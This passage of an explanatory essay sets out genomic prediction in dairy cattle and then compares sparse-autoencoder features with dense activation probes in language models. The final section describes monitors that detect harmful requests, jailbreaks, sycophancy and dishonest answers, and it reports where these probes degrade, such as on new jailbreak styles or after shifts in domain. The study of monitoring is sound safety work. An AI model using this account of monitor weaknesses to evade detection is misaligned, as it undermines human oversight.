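from marker effects: z′(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′y

from relationships: z′Z′(ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹y

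They are equal because (Z′Z + λI)Z′ and Z′(ZZ′ + λI) are the same matrix. ZZ′ contains the similarity between every pair of recorded animals. After scaling, it is called the genomic relationship matrix.

The equivalence holds only when all markers have the same variance. BayesA and BayesB weight some markers more than others and estimate those weights from the records.

With 3,000 bulls and 50,000 markers, GBLUP has to estimate only 3,000 breeding values instead of 50,000 marker effects. *Accuracy of genomic BLUP when considering a genomic relationship matrix* (2019) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity, since breeders could keep their existing BLUP software and change only the relationship matrix. It also notes that the advantage of Bayesian methods seemed to disappear with large reference populations.

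In the relationship version, the information comes from differences in how closely the young animals are related to the recorded ones. Goddard and colleagues point out that if a group of young animals were all equally related to the recorded animals, they would all get the same prediction, and breeders could not rank them. If one of two full brothers shares more DNA with the best recorded bulls, GBLUP gives him a higher prediction.

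### How many records are enough

Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, derived a formula for the accuracy of genome-wide prediction. They wrote mainly about human disease, but breeders use the formula for livestock too:

accuracy = √( Nh² / (Nh² + M) )

N is the number of records, h² is their heritability, and M is the number of independent segments whose effects must be estimated.

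To derive the formula above, suppose the records have a variance of 1, so the true genetic values have a variance of h². Sampling error in each segment's estimated effect adds about 1/N to the variance of a new animal's prediction, which adds up to M/N over M segments. The predictions then have a variance of h² + M/N, of which only h² reflects true genetic differences. Their correlation with the true values is therefore the square root of h²/(h² + M/N).

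Daetwyler and colleagues estimated the effects one at a time and did not shrink them. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion would not change the ranking of the animals, so the formula also approximates the accuracy of BLUP. In their simulations with as many records as segments and a heritability of 0.5, the accuracy was between 0.576 and 0.579, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.577.

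Many reference populations consist of progeny-tested bulls. Breeders can then use the bulls' evaluations as records and replace h² with the reliability of those evaluations, as *A Function Accounting for Training Set Size and Marker Density to Model the Average Accuracy of Genomic Prediction* (2013) explains. If M is 1,000, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Animals in the reference population | Bulls with evaluations of reliability 0.8 | Cows with one record each, heritability 0.25 |
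|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Since only the product of N and h² matters, one such bull is worth about three cows.

The number of QTL does not appear in the formula. When Daetwyler and colleagues set 95 percent of the simulated effects to zero and kept the total genetic variance the same, the accuracy at a heritability of 0.5 hardly changed. *Using the Pareto principle in genome-wide breeding value estimation* (2011) also found that GBLUP's accuracy depended little on the number of QTL. GBLUP is therefore about as accurate for a trait affected by a few large genes as for one affected by many small ones.

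The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the markers capture all the genetic variance.

### Why cattle have few independent segments

Cattle inherit neighbouring markers together, so a stretch of chromosome behaves almost as a single unit. Breeders using a chip with 50,000 markers therefore have fewer than 50,000 separate effects to estimate. The effective number of units, M, depends mainly on the effective population size.

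Two animals descended from one ancestor may have inherited the same stretch of its DNA. Recombination breaks this stretch up a little more each generation. If the ancestor lived t generations ago, 2t rounds of recombination separate the two animals, and the shared pieces average about 100/(2t) cM. They average about 10 cM for an ancestor five generations back and about 1 cM for one 50 generations back.

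In a small population, two animals usually have a recent common ancestor, so they share long chromosome segments. Geneticists generally regard small population size as the main cause of linkage disequilibrium in livestock (Hayes and Daetwyler, 2015, *Genomic Selection*). There are millions of Holstein cows, but the breed's recent effective population size is only about 100, because breeders have used so few bulls.

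Goddard and colleagues approximate the number of segments as

M = 2 × N_e × L × c / ln(2 × N_e × L)

where N_e is the effective population size, L is the average chromosome length in units of 100 cM, and c is the number of chromosomes. For 30 chromosomes of 100 cM and an effective size of 100, M is about 1,130. With the same genome and an effective size of 10,000, it would be about 60,600, and 3,000 progeny-tested bulls would give an accuracy of only about 0.20.

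These figures are rough, since geneticists disagree about how to calculate M. A simpler formula, 2 × N_e × L × c, gives 6,000 for the same cattle population, and the accuracy with 3,000 bulls would then be 0.53 instead of about 0.82. *Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits in Hanwoo beef cattle* (2017) compared the accuracy observed in Korean cattle with predictions based on two formulas for M. The observed accuracy fell between the two predictions. The Daetwyler formula is therefore more useful for showing how accuracy grows with the number of records than for forecasting it exactly.

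Long segments also mean that breeders need fewer markers. Goddard and colleagues report that about 50,000 SNPs captured nearly all the genetic variance in Holsteins. In humans, whose effective population size is much larger, 600,000 SNPs captured only about half of the genetic variance in height.

### What markers capture through relatives and through nearby genes

A marker can help predict a trait even when no relevant gene is near it. Suppose an outstanding bull has hundreds of descendants in the reference population. Many of them inherited both his good genes and some marker variants that are otherwise uncommon in the breed. The model will assign those variants positive effects, including any on chromosomes with no gene for the trait. A calf that carries several of them is probably the bull's descendant, so its higher prediction is justified. But a breeder with an accurate pedigree would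 already know that the calf is related to the bull.

Markers also trace what a calf inherited from each parent. The French programme used them this way for a few regions, and genome-wide prediction does so for the whole genome. But markers far from a QTL help only if the calf has close relatives with records.

The third source is population-wide disequilibrium between a marker and a causal variant very close to it, which was the original basis for the 2001 method. It can help prediction for animals with no close relatives in the reference population.

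The three sources fade at different rates. A bull contributes half of his calf's genes but, on average, only 3 percent of the genes of a descendant five generations later. Over those five generations, disequilibrium falls to 59 percent of its original level when the recombination rate is 10 percent, but only to 95 percent when the rate is 1 percent.

Accurate predictions for the offspring of recorded animals therefore do not show that the model has located the causal genes. Dekkers notes that most tests on real data use such offspring, and that these predictions rely heavily on relationships within and between families. This reliance may also help explain why BLUP did about as well as the Bayesian methods in those tests. Meuwissen (2009), in *Accuracy of breeding values of 'unrelated' individuals predicted by dense SNP genotyping*, raised the same concern about earlier simulations, which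 had shown high accuracy when the recorded and predicted animals were closely related.

Breeders can separate the sources with two tests. Comparing genomic with pedigree predictions for the same young bulls shows what the markers add to known relationships. Predicting animals several generations removed from the reference population, or with no close relatives in it, shows how much accuracy comes from markers near causal variants. A breeder who adds new records every generation can use all three sources, because the next young bulls will always be close relatives of recorded animals. A breeder who wants to use the same marker effects for many generations has to rely mainly on markers near causal variants.

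## What did genome-wide prediction deliver, and do known genes still add anything?

Genome-wide prediction needs thousands of animals with both dense marker data and good trait records. Dairy breeders already had the records and had kept the DNA. In the United States, insemination companies routinely sent semen from young bulls entering progeny tests to a national store, the Cooperative Dairy DNA Repository. Once laboratories could read enough markers at a reasonable price, breeders could build a reference population from bulls they had already tested.

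Illumina's BovineSNP50 chip made this possible in 2007 and 2008. It reads about 54,000 SNPs spread evenly over the chromosomes. Its designers picked SNPs that vary in many breeds, so the same chip could work for most of the world's dairy cattle.

### The first large test in North America

VanRaden, Van Tassell and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability of genomic predictions for North American Holstein bulls*, used the chip to repeat a past selection decision. They used a reference population of 3,576 Holstein bulls born before 1999, with the evaluations breeders had in August 2003, to predict the merit of 1,759 bulls born between 1999 and 2002. They then checked the predictions against the records the younger bulls' daughters had produced by 2008. The two groups had more than ten million daughters with records, an average of 1,949 per bull.

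The researchers kept 38,416 of the SNPs, leaving out those with a very rare variant in Holsteins and those that nearly duplicated another SNP. They combined the genomic predictions with the ordinary pedigree estimates and obtained these reliabilities:

| Trait | Heritability | Pedigree only | With genomic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Protein yield | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
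| Fat percentage | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Length of productive life | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Calving ease (sire) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Average of 27 traits | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The average reliability was 0.50, the same as a breeder would get from knowing both parents' breeding values perfectly. Accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.71, and the added information was equivalent to milk records from about 11 daughters.

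The contrast with the older method is clearest for protein yield. In the French check of 899 bulls, markers at a few QTL had raised the correlation with later daughter records by 0.001, while genomic prediction raised it by about 0.17 in North America. The many differences between the two populations can hardly explain so large a gap.

The improvement in reliability is better established than the reliabilities themselves. VanRaden and colleagues corrected their results for noise in the daughters' records and for breeders' earlier selection of the bulls' parents. The selection correction adds the same amount to the pedigree and genomic reliabilities, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. For net merit, an index of a cow's lifetime profitability, the published reliabilities are 0.30 for pedigree and 0.53 for genomic prediction. Without the selection correction, they would be 0.14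 and 0.37.

Reliability also fell short of the average of 0.63 predicted by theory. VanRaden and colleagues suggest this is partly because the real QTL lie between the markers. But adding markers brought diminishing returns. A quarter of the SNPs gave about 80 percent of the improvement over pedigree, and half gave about 90 percent.

Genomic prediction improved as the number of reference bulls grew. It explained an extra 4 percent of the variation in daughters' net merit with 1,151 reference bulls and an extra 17 percent with 3,576. The researchers tested the smaller reference populations on only a few hundred young bulls, so the results for those populations are imprecise, but the trend agrees with the Daetwyler formula. They concluded that small populations would not benefit as much.

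### From test to routine use

The first official US genomic evaluations, for Holsteins and Jerseys, came out in January 2009. By the end of that year, the Canadian Dairy Network had received marker data on 34,323 North American Holsteins, including nearly 15,000 young bulls and more than 10,000 heifers and cows. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most US inseminations used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. Chips with fewer SNPs then made it affordable to test many more females.

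García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the effect of genome-wide prediction on US Holsteins after seven years. The average age of a bull's sire when the bull was born had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half, and the average age of its dam from about four years to nearly two and a half. The yearly rate of genetic gain had risen by 50 to 100 percent for milk, fat and protein yield, and to three or four times its earlier level for traits with low heritability, such as fertility and length of productive life.

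The timing and the sharp fall in parents' ages leave little doubt that genomic selection caused much of this. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that it caused all of it, because breeders also change their goals. For example, the US net merit index changed in 2006 to include stillbirths. The trade magazine *Hoard's Dairyman* put the benefit of genomic selection at roughly $50 per cow per year in *Genomics has added $50 per cow per year*.

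### More accurate, or just younger?

Genomic prediction is much more accurate than prediction from pedigree, but less accurate than a completed progeny test. When breeders began to use bulls as soon as they were mature, they gave up some accuracy to save time. VanRaden (2008), in *Genomic Data and Cooperation*, had forecast that this would raise the yearly gain from 0.23 to 0.37 genetic standard deviations, assuming a reliability of 0.60 for net merit and sires aged two instead of six.

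The formula for yearly response separates the two effects. Suppose breeders keep the best tenth of the young bulls, as in the Israeli example, and select for net merit, which has a heritability of 0.20. The young bulls' accuracies below come from the North American test and are not corrected for earlier selection.

| How breeders choose bulls | Accuracy | Generation interval | Response per year |
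|---|---|---|---|
| After a progeny test with 100 daughters | 0.92 | 6 years | 0.27 |
| As calves, by pedigree | 0.37 | 2 years | 0.32 |
| As calves, by genomic prediction | 0.61 | 2 years | 0.53 |

Using younger bulls on pedigree alone would raise the response by about a fifth, and even that is optimistic because full brothers have identical pedigree estimates. Adding genomic prediction brings the response to about twice the original level. But breeders who kept the progeny test and used the markers only to choose which bulls entered it would gain little, as the French programme had found. Most of the gain came from no longer waiting for progeny-test results, which the markers made worthwhile.

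French data are consistent with this. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls born before and after the switch to genomic selection. Yearly gain rose by 50 percent in Montbéliardes, 71 percent in Normandes and 33 percent in Holsteins, while generation intervals shortened by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2. With the same gain per generation as before, yearly gain would have risen by 70, 90 and 100 percent, so gain per generation must have fallen by roughly 10 percent in the first two breeds and by a third in Holsteins. In US Holsteins, García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the superiority of selected parents in yield traits stayed fairly stable while their ages dropped.

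Accuracy mattered more for traits with low heritability. A progeny test with 100 daughters gives a reliability of about 0.89 for milk yield but only about 0.50 for daughter pregnancy rate, which measures how readily cows conceive again. Genomic prediction for a calf had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.41 for the same traits, so a breeder selecting for fertility lost little accuracy by not waiting for a progeny test. This probably helps explain why fertility improved so much faster than before, though shorter generation intervals also contributed.

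Faster turnover also increased inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average inbreeding in genotyped North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, as measured from long stretches of DNA where an animal's two chromosomes match.

### France keeps its QTL and adds hundreds more

French researchers had the same chip but at first used it differently. In *Genomic selection in French dairy cattle*, Boichard and colleagues recall that they trusted marker-assisted selection more than genomic selection because they had experience with it. Their first marker-assisted programme had cut the number of bulls entering the progeny test by 15 percent, which saved enough to pay for the programme. They also thought many precisely mapped QTL might predict as well as the whole genome.

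Fritz, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) report in *Utilisation des résultats de cartographie fine de QTL en sélection* that the new search, which used marker data on 2,837 bulls, found about 300 QTL in each of the three main breeds, across 20 traits. They expected 29 false positives per breed because they had tested 20 traits on 29 chromosomes at the 5 percent level.

Most of the QTL the team went on to use each explained between 1.5 and 6 percent of a trait's genetic variance, much less than the team had estimated earlier. In 2003, four or five QTL had appeared to explain half of the variance in a typical trait. In the new evaluation, it took 20 to 40 QTL to explain about 60 percent, as one would expect if the winner's curse had inflated the early estimates.

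The evaluation that began in October 2008 tracked each QTL with a haplotype of about five neighbouring SNPs. These SNPs were so close to the QTL that a haplotype had the same effect in every family, so breeders no longer had to estimate its effect separately for each one. Fritz and colleagues forecast reliabilities near 0.50 for young animals. In their simulation, reliability depended mainly on how much of the variance the QTL explained. For a fertility trait with a heritability of 0.02, reliability rose from 0.22 to 0.52 when three QTL explained 45 percent of the variance. For a measure of udder health with a heritability of 0.15, it rose only from 0.27 to 0.35, because the QTL explained 25 percent.

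They then tested the model on 468 young Holstein bulls, using the information available in 2004. The correlation with the bulls' 2008 evaluations rose from 0.40 to 0.64 for milk yield, and from 0.52 to 0.77 for protein percentage. The original markers had added an average of 0.043. But the 468 bulls came from the same project that had mapped the QTL, and Fritz and colleagues do not say that they excluded these bulls when choosing which QTL to follow. If the bulls were included, the test was too favourable.

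The French team soon adopted a much looser significance threshold, which let it include 200 to 300 QTL per trait, many of them probably false. Predictions improved strongly and were best with about 200 QTL. At that number, they were as good as those from every alternative method the team had tried. A later paper, also titled *Genomic selection in French dairy cattle*, reports that by 2012 the evaluation followed 300 to 700 chromosome regions per trait, or one every 4 to 10 cM in a genome of 3,000 cM.

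So the French programme reached good predictions by no longer trying to be sure about each locus. It still called its regions QTL, but it used statistical procedures to choose them for their contribution to prediction, and nobody knew which genes most of them contained. The researchers found this model more efficient than the others they tested, so focusing on regions associated with a trait may have helped somewhat. They had also enlarged the Holstein reference population to 18,300 bulls by pooling data with other European countries, which would have helped any model.

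### How few markers are enough?

Moser, Khatkar and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of direct genomic values in Holstein bulls and cows*, tested how well a small set of markers can predict. They fitted 42,576 SNPs to the records of 1,847 Australian Holstein bulls and ranked the SNPs by the size of their estimated effects on each trait. They then made predictions for 297 younger bulls, using either the top-ranked SNPs for each trait or a single set of evenly spaced SNPs for all traits. The table gives the average accuracy over nine traits, as a percentage of the accuracy with all the SNPs.

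| Number of SNPs | Top-ranked for each trait | One evenly spaced set |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 89 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 85 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 61 |
| 500 | 78 | 62 |
| 300 | 72 | 58 |
| 100 | 59 | 40 |

For the evenly spaced set in the table, Moser and colleagues picked the SNP in each interval whose rarer variant was most common, since such a SNP carries more information. In other versions, they picked the SNP that ranked highest for an index of profitability. With 5,000 SNPs, one of these versions reached 92 percent, better than the sets made for each trait. SNPs picked by position alone did 5 to 17 percent worse than these ranked sets.

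With only 100 markers, choosing the top-ranked SNPs clearly improves accuracy. But this gives little support to selection on a few loci, because those hundred SNPs still lost two fifths of the accuracy, and the researchers could identify them only after testing a large reference population for all 42,576. The best SNPs also differed between traits, and no SNP ranked among the top 5,000 for all nine. A breeder who selects on many traits would need a separate set for each, and a chip that combined them might save little money.

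By contrast, a few thousand evenly spaced SNPs work for every trait. Laboratories can also use them to infer most of an animal's missing markers from relatives tested with a denser chip.

### What a large known gene adds

Fat percentage was an exception in the Australian data because of *DGAT1*. Of the 300 top-ranked SNPs, 11 lay near the gene, and the one closest to the known mutation ranked first. With one statistical method, predictions were best with 900 SNPs for fat percentage and 28,000 for overall type, the combined score for a cow's build. Moser and colleagues found these numbers by trying many set sizes on the same young bulls, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the contrast fits what geneticists know about the two traits.

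The North American test shows how much a breeder gains by allowing for such a gene. VanRaden and colleagues compared a linear model, equivalent to BLUP, with a nonlinear one that, like BayesA, shrinks large effects less. These are the shares of variation in the younger bulls' daughter records that each method explained:

| Trait | Pedigree | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat percentage | 25% | 55% | 63% |
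| Protein percentage | 28% | 51% | 58% |
| Milk yield | 28% | 47% | 49% |
| Protein yield | 27% | 47% | 47% |
| Net merit | 11% | 28% | 28% |

The nonlinear model improved prediction for the two traits affected by a gene of large effect, *DGAT1* for fat percentage and probably *ABCG2* for protein percentage. Averaged over all 27 traits, it explained only about 1 percent more of the variation than the linear model. Even for fat percentage, the linear model, which treats all markers alike, had already produced most of the improvement over pedigree-based prediction.

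The nonlinear model detected the large effects near *DGAT1* from the records alone. Breeders could therefore get this benefit without identifying the gene, although its earlier discovery reassured them that the effect was real.

### Reading the whole genome

Sequencing offered a more ambitious way to use causal mutations. A chip reads only the SNPs its designers chose, which rarely include the mutations that affect a trait. A full DNA sequence includes millions of variants, which should include most of the causal ones. Early simulations predicted that sequence data would raise accuracy substantially.

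Johnsson's 2023 review, *The big challenge for livestock genomics is to make sequence data pay*, found that the benefits of using sequence data were mostly small and inconsistent. Several studies replaced the chip's SNPs with millions of sequence variants and gained little or nothing. Raymond and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell, because the many variants with no effect made it harder to estimate the effects of the others.

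It worked better to search the sequence for variants associated with a trait and add only those to the chip data. In US dairy cattle, this raised reliability by an average of 2.7 percentage points. In pigs, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, but not in every line or for every trait. In Australian sheep, the average gains were larger, at 8 to 10 points. Two other studies, both using the same data, found no benefit.

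Fragomeni and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that researchers had added the wrong variants, in a simulation where every causal variant was known. Adding all of them to the chip data improved accuracy only modestly. Large gains also required the true size of each variant's effect, which the team could not estimate well enough from the simulated records.

The Daetwyler formula suggests why. In the earlier example with 1,130 segments and 3,000 progeny-tested bulls, it gives a reliability of 0.68, and the missing 0.32 is due entirely to errors in the estimated effects. A geneticist who found the causal variant in every segment would still have to estimate 1,130 effects from the same 3,000 bulls, and the errors would be the same size.

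Johnsson gives a similar account. Since a chip with 50,000 SNPs already tracks most of the segments that vary within a breed, another marker on one of those segments adds almost no information. If a segment contains a causal variant and 20 others that have no effect but always accompany it, breeders cannot tell from the records which one matters, and they don't need to know in order to predict the next generation of the same breed.

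Causal knowledge could still improve predictions if it came from a source other than the trait records. In a simulation by Pérez-Enciso and colleagues, giving more weight to variants in the right genes improved predictions, provided that researchers had identified those genes accurately. This is the argument for functional annotation, which uses laboratory evidence about what each stretch of DNA does, such as whether it is active in the udder. Researchers could use this evidence to give more weight to variants likely to have larger effects. The benefit depends on how often the annotation is right, and the disputes over *ABCG2* and osteopontin show how easily a plausible gene can mislead researchers.

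### Other breeds and later generations

Genome-wide prediction works best for close relatives of the reference animals. VanRaden and colleagues warned that the marker effects they estimated could be much less reliable in other populations. Many of their Holsteins shared pieces of DNA a tenth to a quarter of a chromosome long, inherited from a few famous bulls four to ten generations back. A few hundred markers per chromosome can trace pieces of that size, but animals of another breed do not share those pieces.

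Boichard and colleagues estimated that the common pieces are around 10,000 to 20,000 DNA letters long across breeds, compared with several hundred thousand within a breed. The 50,000-SNP chip has one informative marker every 70,000 letters, so across breeds a QTL and its nearest marker will often lie on different pieces. A marker variant that accompanies the good QTL variant in Holsteins may then accompany the poor one in Normandes. A denser chip with about 800,000 SNPs has a marker every 4,000 letters, which should solve this part of the problem.

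But denser markers don't help with a QTL if every animal in the breed has the same variant. At most a third of the QTL that the French team detected were shared between breeds, although most of the well-known large ones were. Some of the others may also be shared but weren't detected in one of the breeds.

In the studies Johnsson reviewed, sequence data improved predictions across breeds only slightly. In pigs, combining several genetic lines in one reference population gave worse predictions than using a single line, even with sequence data. But sequence data improved the combined predictions more than the single-line ones, which partly supports the idea that causal variants help most when animals are distantly related.

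Accuracy also falls from one generation to the next unless breeders regularly re-estimate the marker effects with records from the latest generation. Fritz and colleagues, citing a 2007 simulation study by Muir, expected the drop to be quick. Genomic selection makes these updates more urgent because it lets breeders use younger sires, so generations pass faster. Fewer than two generations pass in ten years with sires aged seven, compared with four when sires are aged two and a half.

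Dairy breeders can keep the reference population current because milk recording continues. Every widely used young bull soon has daughters with records, and he can then join that population. The need is greater for traits that few farms measure, since each new generation requires new measurements.

A test for a known causal variant should stay accurate longer, because it does not depend on linkage disequilibrium. Boichard and colleagues gave this as one reason for keeping to mapped QTL in 2008. They expected closely flanking haplotypes to remain useful for several generations without an updated reference population. They also thought a QTL confirmed in several breeds could help a breed too small to have a large reference population of its own. Moser and colleagues expected predictions from SNPs with large effects to stay accurate longer than those from a sparse, evenly spaced set. Neither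 group had measured this over several generations.

A correctly identified variant may still have different average effects in different breeds. Suppose a variant adds 100 kg of milk, but only in cows that also carry a certain variant of another gene. If 80 percent of cows in one breed carry the second variant, the average effect is 80 kg. In a breed where only 20 percent carry it, the average effect is 20 kg, and a breeder who used the first breed's estimate would overvalue the variant fourfold. Selection can also change the average effect within a breed over time by making the second variant more or less common. Johnsson cites Legarra and colleagues, who derived how much marker effects should shift for this reason.

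Small breeds stand to gain the most from knowing causal variants that work across breeds, but they have the least data to check whether a variant does. *Integrating phenotypic, genetic, and genomic evidence in Sardo Negro cattle* (Díaz Gonzalez, Espin Iturbe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on a Mexican breed kept for both beef and milk. Researchers had marker data on 555 animals but no validated genomic prediction. Even if all 555 had growth records with a heritability of 0.25, and the breed had as few independent segments as Holsteins, the Daetwyler formula would give an accuracy of only 0.33. Geneticists had also tested Zebu breeds, including Sardo Negro, for variants linked to milk traits in other cattle, and found several of the favourable ones at low frequency. Before breeders could select on these variants, someone would have to measure their effects in Sardo Negro, which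 also requires records on many animals.

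## In language models, do a few understood features or a whole-activation probe work better?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, it computes a list of numbers for every token called an activation, often with about 4,000 entries. Developers can record activations to detect something about the text, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime, or change them to alter what the model writes. They can fit a predictor to all the numbers or look for a few components they understand, a choice breeders also had with a SNP chip.

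### Two ways to read an activation

A dense probe gives each activation a score:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.5, 1, 2) and b is −0.5, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Developers usually fit w and b by logistic regression, which turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), here 0.62. They need texts labelled as having or lacking the property, and they usually penalize large squared weights, as in ridge regression.

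A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the activation in two steps:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z contains the strength of each feature, and σ sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The second step tries to rebuild the activation from the features that remain. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

squared difference between h and ĥ + λ × number of nonzero features

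The list z is much longer than h, but the second term keeps most of its entries at zero for any one token. Training requires no labels. Researchers usually label the features afterwards by having a language model describe the texts on which each one is most active.

To detect a property, a developer picks k features and fits a classifier to those alone. Developers often choose the features whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the property, which requires labelled examples.

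### A signal spread over a hundred features

Suppose that an activation combines 100 independent features, and that a dense probe can read all of them. Harmful requests raise the three most informative features by 0.6 standard deviations each and the other 97 by 0.3. A probe that weights each feature by the size of its difference separates harmful from harmless requests by

d = √(sum of the squared differences)

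in standard deviations of the score. Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For normally distributed features, these are the results:

| Features used | Separation d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best one | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Best three | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Best 20 | 1.62 | 0.87 |
| All 100 | 3.13 | 0.99 |

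The best three features account for only 11 percent of the sum of squares, so a classifier that uses them alone misses most of the signal.

Now suppose one feature carries the whole signal, with a difference of 3 standard deviations, and the developer has only five examples of each kind. A probe on that feature has an AUC of 0.98. A dense probe weighted by the differences between the two sample averages has an AUC of only about 0.82, because it also picks up chance differences in the other 99 features. Researchers therefore had good reason to hope that sparse autoencoders would help when labelled examples were scarce or unreliable, if the autoencoder had a feature close to the property they wanted to detect.

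### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines and telling whether one sentence follows from another or whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. They used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their feature classifiers used 16 or 128 of the 16,000 to one million features in each autoencoder. The baselines were logistic regression on the whole activation and four other standard methods, including boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

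With so many classifiers, some would beat the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a developer who picks the best method on validation data, then measures its AUC on separate test data. They compared a developer who has only the five baselines with one who can also use features.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the developer who could use features chose them in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples or varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. The developer sometimes chose features for up to 40 of the datasets, but on average this brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels and compared a 128-feature classifier directly with logistic regression, and again found that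 features did not help.

Results with more features fit the toy example. Classifiers with 128 features did better than those with 16, and autoencoders that left more features active on each token also did better. Performance improved slightly across eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Many researchers expected features to do better when the test texts differ from the training texts, since a classifier with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the whole activation generally did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in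 French, and it was not active on the French phrase.

These results conflicted with a 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found a slight advantage for features on one dataset. Bricken's team took each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token in their 2025 study. When Kantamneni's team also took the highest values, on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks that features won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the dense probes in that comparison still read only the last token. When the team built a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the features' share fell to 8.7 percent. In a post on the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe a repeated pattern in which features looked promising until the team worked hard on a baseline, and then the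 improvement disappeared.

Features did show an advantage on one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a sample from it, the majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single feature active on ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But over all the sentences, the feature and logistic regression had about the same accuracy, and the researchers could also find the bad labels with logistic regression.

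Two smaller comparisons had the same result. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma models. A classifier on features was less accurate than one on raw activations, but easier to interpret, because a few features had large weights and the rest had weights near zero. The classifier on raw activations had thousands of small weights and no large ones. Even a single direction can have small weights on thousands of activation values, so this doesn't prove that many separate components contribute to sycophancy.

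*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which each method could use only one number per category. The researchers used 600 texts to pick either an existing coordinate or an autoencoder feature, then tested it on 1,200 others. The autoencoder features did not beat the existing coordinates. But each autoencoder had only 1,024 features, so this is weak evidence about the much larger autoencoders that developers use.

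### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on a safety task. They tried to detect prompts that ask for harmful help, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusal.

The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training set. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

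Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier using one feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features fitted the training data and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

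The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt activation ĥ, which combines all the active features. This probe was still significantly worse than a dense probe on the new prompts, so using too few features could not be the whole explanation. The autoencoder must also have lost information about harmful intent. The researchers could not tell whether the model has a single component for harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to learn, or has no such component and the dense probe combines many.

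The test slightly favored the dense probe, because the team had first used features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The dense probe might otherwise have relied on those differences. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also worked on the study of 113 datasets, and both teams used versions of Gemma 2 9B, so the two results are not fully independent.

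### When positive examples are rare

A developer who wants to catch a rare kind of misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They tested probes on detecting spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and on detecting dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, where the model, when pressured, contradicted its own answers to neutral questions.

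With one to ten positive examples, training probes on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of only as many negatives as positives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit was 0.007 or less. Having a language model write variations on the few spam examples helped about as much as doubling their number, but too many variations made the probes worse.

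AUC alone can make a monitor look better than it is. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also measured the share of positives that a probe catches at a 1 percent false alarm rate. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised this share by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. But when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of email, the share fell by 3 points.

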